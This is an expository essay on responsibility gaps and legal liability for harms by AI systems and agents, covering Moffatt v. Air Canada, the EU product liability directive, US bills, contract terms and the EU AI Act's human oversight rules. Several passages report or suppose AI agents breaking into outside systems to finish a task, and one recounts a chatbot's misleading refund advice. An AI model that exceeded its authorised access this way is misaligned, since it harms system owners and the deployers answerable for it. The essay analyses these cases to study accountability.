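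Their side has a strong argument, which is that deploying an unpredictable machine is a choice. If someone throws bricks off a roof blindfolded, his lack of control over where they land is a reason to blame him. Königs, quoted in Marc Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), writes that a vehicle's unpredictability "does not mean that the engineer is not responsible". A manufacturer, programmer or operator who was careless is to blame however autonomous the machine was.

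If instead everybody was careful, the harm was an accident, and people already live with accidents. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people still build them. Institutions can deal with such accidents by assigning duties. A law can require a deployer to test its agent, buy insurance and compensate victims, which gives the deployer a reason to be careful whether or not anyone is guilty.

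Champagne objects that a "responsibility gap" is bad by definition, so being relaxed about one makes no more sense than being relaxed about a calamity. This argument is weak, because Matthias could have chosen a more neutral name, and a name can't settle whether something is harmful. Champagne's better argument is that blame deters people, and that even "a company run by saints" would have no say in what a truly autonomous robot did after its release. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he says nobody has built such a robot yet. The furniture maker's agent is nothing like that, since its developer can measure how often it confuses two names and can stop it from paying either one. Champagne also accepts that society can demand answers from the people who release a machine, which is most of what his opponents want.

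For ordinary business agents, then, the deniers are largely right about culpability. Either someone was careless or the loss was a tolerable accident. But the bridge comparison is less convincing when we have to decide which it was. Engineers have had a long time to agree on how to build a bridge carefully, but there is no comparable agreement about agents, and the models behind them change every few months. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that engineers would set the standard themselves and then sincerely conclude that they had met it. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

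The company that deploys an agent may have reasonably trusted the software company that sold it, which trusted the developer of the underlying model. Being careless about a small risk is less serious than knowingly causing a death, so the blame that investigators find may be far too small to satisfy a grieving family. Duties to insure and compensate get the victim paid, but they don't provide an explanation.

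### Blaming the nearest person

When the causes of a harm are obscure, it is convenient to blame the person who last touched the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this danger after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it. Automation often spreads control among designers, managers and software, but courts and newspapers still look for the individual at the controls, as they have after real accidents.

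This is in one sense the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody gets the blame, but both can occur in the same event. If nobody deserved blame for the £40,000 payment and the company dismissed Maria anyway, there would still be a responsibility gap, and she would have been blamed unfairly. Anyone who counted gaps by looking for cases where nobody was blamed would miss this one, because the file would record that a clerk was dismissed for approving an incorrect payment.

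An organisation can also leave nobody to blame for a decision. The economist Dan Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or system makes a decision and nobody has to answer for it. One of his examples is from Schiphol airport in 1999, where staff of the airline KLM put 440 live squirrels through a shredder because the animals lacked the right import papers. The staff were following a policy, and whoever wrote it had presumably not considered this situation. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. In an accountability sink, complaints reach only people who can't change anything.

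An AI agent would work well as an accountability sink, meaning a system that decisions can be blamed on so that no person has to answer for them. Harlow Timber's owner could spend a week calling a helpline where polite people tell him that the system shows the invoice as paid.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because people often face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare them part of the burden. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two dying patients might be grateful for that. But the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would still want to know how the machine chose. It seems reasonable to spare the doctor the guilt as long as the hospital must explain and defend the rule the machine used.

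### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to avoid both scapegoating people and leaving harms that nobody answers for. They propose "meaningful human control", an idea that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018, with two conditions that apply to the whole arrangement of people, rules and software.

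The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The furniture maker wants to pay whoever delivered the timber. An agent that pays whoever has the most similar name does not track that reason reliably. If the company holds every payment above £10,000 until someone phones the supplier, the arrangement tracks that reason better, even though the agent is no more capable.

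The second condition, tracing, requires that for every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold her responsible for that action, and be capable of living up to that role. Maria does not meet this condition, because nobody told her that the agent confused names and she had no time to look for mistakes. The finance director might meet it if she had tested the agent on similar names and had the power to limit its payments.

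On this theory, being able to stop a machine is not enough for meaningful human control. Maria had control in the engineer's sense, because no payment could leave without her click, but hardly any of that control was meaningful. A driverless car in a lane reserved for it, with signs it can read, may be under meaningful human control even though nobody is watching it. The theory improves on rules that only require a human somewhere in the process.

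However, the theory depends heavily on what counts as "relevant" and "sufficient". A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the company wanted to test unfinished features on public roads and that the state wanted to attract technology companies. The car arguably served both purposes quite well. Somebody has to make the moral judgement that the pedestrian's reasons should have counted for more, and the theory presupposes that judgement.

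Tracing also has no threshold for how well the finance director must understand the agent, such as how many pairs of similar names she must test. A company could give her an hour of training, have her sign a form to confirm that she knows the agent's limits, and declare the condition met. An auditor could check this by giving her 50 invoices and asking her to predict which ones the agent will get wrong. If she does no better than chance, the form is no evidence that she understands the agent.

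### Electronic persons

A more radical proposal is to hold the machine itself legally responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea had appeared in a 2016 draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg.

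The proposal has a precedent in company law. Companies have no feelings either, but the law treats them as persons so that they can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. An electronic person with its own money would also give victims a single defendant, so they wouldn't have to work out which of the many people involved had caused the harm.

Critics mainly worry about where the money for damages would come from. Suppose the furniture maker's agent were a legal person that had bought the timber in its own name, and that the company had given it £5,000. Harlow Timber could win a £40,000 claim but would recover only £5,000, and the company would keep the timber and its profits. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use electronic persons this way to shield themselves from liability. More than 150 experts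 signed an open letter against the proposal the following year.

Supporters could answer that limited companies create the same risk, and that the law could require every electronic person to carry enough insurance. But the insurance would then protect the victim, and the law could require the deployer to buy it instead. Personhood seems to add only a way for the deployer to avoid being sued.

Making AI systems "electronic persons" would do even less to settle who deserves blame. Danaher cites a study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more autonomously. He worries that manufacturers could exploit this tendency by designing robots that attract blame the manufacturers deserve. Legal personhood would give manufacturers an official way to shift that blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that deciding who pays for a harm leaves open who should have prevented it.

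The European Parliament abandoned the idea of legal personhood for AI fairly quickly. In its 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Pope Leo still saw a need to oppose the idea in October 2026.

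## Who is liable after an AI system causes harm

A court can order compensation for what an AI system did only if there is a defendant the law recognizes and a legal reason to make that defendant pay. The best-known example so far is a dispute over two airline tickets.

### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air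 Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase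 is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often attribute it to Air Canada.

He called this "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two addition mistakes of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

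The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000 (Lerners, *It was my chatbot not me*). In an email to other academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline supplied neither the relevant contract terms nor any information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers therefore never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. A case would be much harder if the airline could prove it had tested its chatbot for months and found one wrong answer in 10,000. The ruling is decent evidence that a company can't avoid responsibility for its chatbot, but it gives little indication of how careful the company has to be.

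### Carelessness, employees and tools

Moffatt won on a form of negligence, which is the most general legal basis for making someone pay for a harm. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published it in July 2026. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the statement bases liability either on responsibilities someone has accepted, usually in a contract, or on duties the law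 imposes on everyone. Negligence is likely to be the main basis for a claim where there is no contract.

A contract can make it much simpler to recover money, as the furniture maker's wrong payment shows. Harlow Timber can claim its £40,000 as a debt, without proving that anybody was careless. To recover the money from the software company in negligence, if their contract allows such a claim, the furniture maker has to show that a reasonable developer would have tested the agent on similar names. Nobody has settled what a reasonable developer of invoice agents does, so each side would probably hire an expert. English courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, for instance by giving advice. The company that built the underlying model is even less likely to be liable. Legal IT Insider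 reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's wrong, even if the employer was not careless. An AI agent can do an employee's work, but in English law it has no duties that it could breach, so it cannot commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. The taskforce therefore concludes that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* adds that employers may be liable for employees who use AI negligently.

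A claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to argue that Maria was careless when she approved 200 payments in 15 minutes, even though the company would pay. It seems fairer, and probably easier, to argue that the company was careless in giving her only 15 minutes. Some organisations also have duties that they can't pass on. Mills & Reeve points out that the taskforce's final statement includes a new discussion of these duties in sectors such as healthcare, where an organisation may remain liable for harm involving AI.

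American law holds the deployer liable more directly, by treating the agent as a tool. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes, but a company can't use that defense for a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also allows software to make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. If the furniture maker were American and its agent ordered 900 tonnes of oak, the company would probably be bound by the order.

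A software vendor is a company, so it can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that the maker of an AI hiring tool was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent.

Treating software as a tool works less well for laws that require a guilty mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. An AI agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The agent has no intent in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not know about the break-in. An employer who told an employee to finish the task "whatever it takes" would be in a similar position, except that prosecutors could charge the employee.

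### The owner of a dog

A proposal from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center would borrow from existing law on dogs and their owners to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Like an AI system, a dog can act without instructions and can't be sued.

Under the traditional English and American rule, an owner who knows that a dog is unusually dangerous must pay for the harm it does, even if the owner kept it carefully. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one-bite rule", because an owner may first learn that a dog is dangerous when it bites someone. California and many other states make owners pay for bites even if the dog had always been friendly, and neither rule requires proof of what the dog intended.

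The comparison with a dog owner suits a deployer quite well. The furniture maker chooses the agent, decides which accounts it can reach and can restrict what it does, for example with a £10,000 limit. Under the one-bite rule, the company might not pay the first time the agent confused two names, but it would pay every time after. Under the Californian rule, it would pay from the start, which seems better suited to agents because the first mistake could cost £40,000.

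A single model may also be used by thousands of companies at once, which makes it hard to apply the one-bite rule, under which dog owners are liable once they have reason to know their dog is dangerous. If the model confused two suppliers at a bakery last month, it is unclear whether a furniture maker using the same model has been put on notice. Dog owners don't have to keep up with the behaviour of other people's dogs, but the developer receives complaints from all its customers and may well know about the error. Unlike a dog breeder, the developer can also change its product overnight. A rule that covers only owners therefore leaves out the developer, who knows the most, and product liability addresses that gap.

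### When software is a defective product

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A person injured by an exploding kettle must prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that an engineer was careless.

Product liability law has so far helped few people harmed by software. According to SCL's account of the taskforce's statement, the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only if it is part of a physical product, such as a robot lawnmower, which excludes most standalone AI services. In the United States, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

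The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its introductory paragraphs explain that this includes software in the cloud, and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information on its own does not count as a product, nor does free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Member states must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market, or that a business first puts into use, on or after that date.

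Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent to tidy her computer, and it deletes her family photographs. She has to show that the agent did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. A court can consider how the developer described the agent, how people could be expected to use it, its cybersecurity, and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

The claimant can't inspect how the agent works, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive requires the court to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that are necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the material in a form she can understand. Without that requirement, the developer of an AI agent might hand over a million lines of logs.

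The directive also requires courts to presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. They must presume the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, courts must presume the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

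If the developer is in California, the teacher may not want to sue there. The directive gives her other possible defendants.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The agent was defective and caused the damage |
| The maker of a defective component, probably including the underlying model | The component made the agent defective, and the agent's developer had integrated it or agreed to its integration |
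| A company that substantially changed the agent | It acted outside the developer's control and then supplied the agent or put it into service |
| The importer or the developer's authorised representative | The developer is outside the EU |
| A warehousing and delivery company | The developer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative inside it |
| A distributor and, on certain conditions, an online marketplace | The teacher can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor or marketplace fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking |

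A foreign developer remains liable even if there is an importer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the teacher can demand the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. The list of liable parties best fits physical goods such as kettles. An agent that a Californian company sells directly over the internet has no warehouse and perhaps no importer in the usual sense, so the teacher might find nobody to claim against nearer than California unless the developer has appointed a representative.

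Developers keep some defences. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably appeared after they sold the product, but not if it comes from software or updates still under their control, or from missing safety updates. A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This is close to Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody could have foreseen what a learning machine would do. But the defence depends on what science could have discovered, not on what the developer found, so it looks weak if an outside tester can quickly reproduce the fault. Member states may also keep existing laws that rule out this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

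### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies cannot. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses that data privately. If an agent ruined a freelancer's laptop by overheating it, and she used the laptop both for work and privately, she could claim for the laptop but not for client files that she also used privately.

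The directive also does not cover purely financial loss. The furniture maker's £40,000 loss would fall outside it even if every company involved were in the EU, because the furniture maker is a company and lost only money. Moffatt, the claimant in the best-known AI liability ruling, was a person but also lost only money, so the directive would not cover that claim either.

The list of defendants also excludes an ordinary deployer, unless it developed the agent, put its own name on it or substantially changed it. A hospital that bought an agent without defects and let it set doses unsupervised would not be liable under the directive. The patient would have to sue under national law and usually prove that the hospital was at fault.

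In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage from AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, the hospital patient depends on what the national courts allow, while the teacher can use EU rules to make a developer disclose its files.

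### Britain, California and Congress

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on similar reforms. Its paper *Product liability* provisionally proposes to define software and AI systems as products, with or without a physical object. It would let courts presume a defect in some cases and add a "risk-sharing mechanism" for claims that are exceptionally hard to prove. People could also claim for lost data and for property they use both privately and at work. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to report late in 2027. Parliament would still have to act before the law changed.

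The commission also gives a reason to be cautious about the existing law. Strict liability was supposed to make claims simple by removing the need to prove fault. But reported cases under the 1987 Act are few and suggest that claimants can find it very hard to prove a defect, particularly in technical disputes, where they still need an expert.

California has taken a narrower approach with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument, which failed without such a rule, would also fail under this one. The statute creates no new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. A good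 lawyer may therefore be able to recast the banned defence as an argument that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do.

In Congress, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. As the technology news site MeriTalk describes it, the bill treats two groups differently:

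- **Operators** would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

The developers' test is stricter than it looks, because anyone who builds a leading model today has reason to know that it can hack. Nearly every case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. For operators, much depends on whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk's summary attributes it to the agent, while Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Recklessness normally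 means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If prosecutors had to prove that the software did that, the bill would bring back the problem of intent that it is meant to solve.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised that problem at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his view that hacking laws written for human culprits may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent. He thought state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already reach many cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Strict liability would go much further than the bill, since even a developer with excellent safeguards would have to pay.

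Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and AI executives had just signed one at the White House that he described as "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. His reply shows that voluntary commitments are weak, but not that the bill's costs would be small.

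*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, objected to the proposal on principle, comparing it to making a carmaker pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal tells an agent to hack a bank. It doesn't fit when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, because no person is then in the robber's role.

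RedState also doubted that any such bill would get far so late in this Congress, and a bill that had not passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027 would lapse. Competing proposals include Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, written with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, which would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the act would set back American AI and the economy. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

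### "Solely responsible"

Developers use contracts to shift liability towards their customers, even though legislators are trying to make developers more liable. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement makes the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. OpenAI's separate service terms, as captured by the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) in October 2026, make anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT "solely responsible for your GPT Content, Actions, and configurations".

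Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", including what Claude does at the user's direction. Its *Commercial Terms* disclaim responsibility for other companies' features that a customer chooses to use through Anthropic's services. Loyal Agents' (2026) survey of AI companies' terms found that xAI's consumer terms provide the service "as is", leave the risk with the user and cap the company's liability.

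Developers can reasonably argue that customers should bear some of the liability. OpenAI can't know that a furniture maker has two suppliers called Harlow, or that nobody there phones to check before sending £40,000. The customer decides what the agent may do and can hold back large payments. But the furniture maker has no way to tell how often the model confuses similar names, and it lacks the bargaining power to negotiate terms.

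The effect on incentives depends on the size of the cap. Suppose the furniture maker pays its software company £3,000 a year, and the contract limits any claim to one year's fees. The software company would bear £3,000 of a £40,000 loss. It would still pay an engineer £400 to add a check for similar names if that prevented one such loss. It would not pay £10,000 for a more thorough fix, even though the fix would prevent a £40,000 loss.

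These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them. Harlow Timber never accepted the software company's terms, so they don't affect its claim against the furniture maker. The EU directive also forbids contracts that limit the protection it gives an injured person. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), strict product liability is owed to the injured person rather than to the other party to the contract, so a company can't control this risk through its terms of service.

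Business customers have much less protection, because the directive excludes most of their losses, so they have to rely on their contracts. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the taskforce's view that the chain of contracts will often be the most important source of liability in commercial disputes. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a standard contract, but the furniture maker would have to bring a case to find out whether the one in its contract was unreasonable. It could instead look for a supplier with better terms. Loyal Agents points out that a company selling an agent can accept duties to its customers even if the developer of the underlying model accepts none.

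Contracts can also require the customer to supervise the AI system. Anthropic's usage policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals since 12 November 2026, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A customer that ignored this rule would break its contract as well as risk harming someone.

### Paying for harm and preventing it

Hawley expects liability to make AI safer. He told the hearing that if developers knew they would have to pay for what their agents did, maybe they would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train them. The calculations above suggest that liability would lead a developer to take more care, at least if it can afford to pay and has a safeguard worth buying. But a statute is no evidence that such a safeguard exists. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the same hearing that agents work so fast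 and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. A company in that position could respond to a new liability law by slowing its agents down, or it could buy insurance and keep running them as before.

To find out which, someone would have to compare how often agents cause harm before and after the law changes, or in places with different laws. The EU directive will not provide much evidence for some time, since it applies only to products released after 8 December 2026 and injured people have three years to bring a claim. The Air Canada case is also a poor test of deterrence. A year before it lost, the airline wrote that it had noted the chatbot's mistake, after a customer sent it a screenshot. The tribunal gave it 14 days to pay Moffatt $812.02 but did not order it to fix the chatbot.

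## Laws that require a person to supervise in advance

A liability claim can begin only after an AI system has hurt someone. Legislators also try to prevent harm by requiring companies to put a competent person in charge of certain AI systems while they run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules of this kind, though they don't apply yet.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The supervision rules cover only "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), many of these are stand-alone programs for sensitive purposes, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The furniture maker's invoice agent is neither, so even in an EU country the company could let it send £40,000 unsupervised.

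But suppose the furniture maker opens a workshop in Poland and 600 people apply for five jobs there. It buys an AI system to rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use, and asks Ewa, the personnel manager, to oversee the system.

Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable Ewa to:

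- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

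A bare list of names with scores would probably fail this test. If the system marks people down for career gaps, Ewa needs to know that and be able to raise the ranking of a good carpenter who took two years off to look after a parent.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, who are presumably among the main users, on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

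*Article 26*, from the same European Commission guide, lists the deployer's duties. The furniture maker must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the regulator. Beyond these duties, the company can organise the work as it likes.

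For a large company, fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer or the deployer pays them, so the Act requires the furniture maker to appoint Ewa but doesn't make her personally liable. But it doesn't stop the company from dismissing her when something goes wrong.

The furniture maker might instead tell a general-purpose office agent to rank the applicants. The Act could then treat the furniture maker as the developer of a high-risk system, because it had given the agent a high-risk purpose. The company would have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 for software it didn't write. The original developer must normally help by supplying documentation and disclosing known weaknesses, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers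 already use contracts to shift liability in a similar way.

### Later deadlines and older systems

These rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as Ewa's and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

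The amendment leaves Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakens a more general duty. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they must "support the development" of that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Ewa's employer will still have to make sure she is competent once Article 26 applies, but it has to do very little until then.

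Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to every copy of the same type and model. If a developer sells the first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can sell the same design to new customers in 2035 without meeting Article 14, and those customers won't have to appoint an overseer under Article 26. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

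Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act, warned that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, thought this exemption would encourage developers to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

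The exemption is less useful to a developer that keeps improving its product. Few customers in 2035 will want a hiring system from 2027, and replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant change. But the developer has reason to argue that every update is minor, and regulators will have to decide how much a system can change before it becomes a new one.

### A human step that changes nothing

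Ewa's applicants already have some protection from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has no exemption for old software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

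The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because an organization could pay somebody just to click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under those guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what it held about her. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that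 its customers decided whom to lend to.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on it, even though another company sends the rejection letter. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court was also worried that the woman would otherwise get no explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

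It is sensible to judge a human step this way, by its effect on the outcome. The ruling involved two companies, so it doesn't strictly settle what happens when the furniture maker both ranks and rejects applicants itself. But it would be strange if Ewa's routine approval of a ranking changed the legal position when a bank's routine approval of a score did not.

The court didn't define "strongly". Nathan Genicot points out on Verfassungsblog that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion and evidence when another bank weighs it against other factors. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score.

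Article 22 might also change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments to the GDPR. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that member states' first compromise text appeared to drop that change. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

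### Lawyers, brokers and cars

Some professions had rules about who must answer for delegated work long before they had AI agents. American lawyers are responsible for what they file, whoever drafted it. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies this to generative AI. Lawyers may not leave professional judgement to a tool, and must check its output, though how much checking is required depends on the tool and the task. Senior lawyers must set policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

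It doesn't require lawyers to read everything. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to review the whole set by hand. The lawyer can also charge the client for time spent reviewing an AI draft. Maria would have been much better placed to catch the wrong payment if someone had paid for her time to check it. But a junior lawyer with a midnight deadline may have no more freedom to check than she did, and that lawyer's signature would then give less assurance that the work was reviewed.

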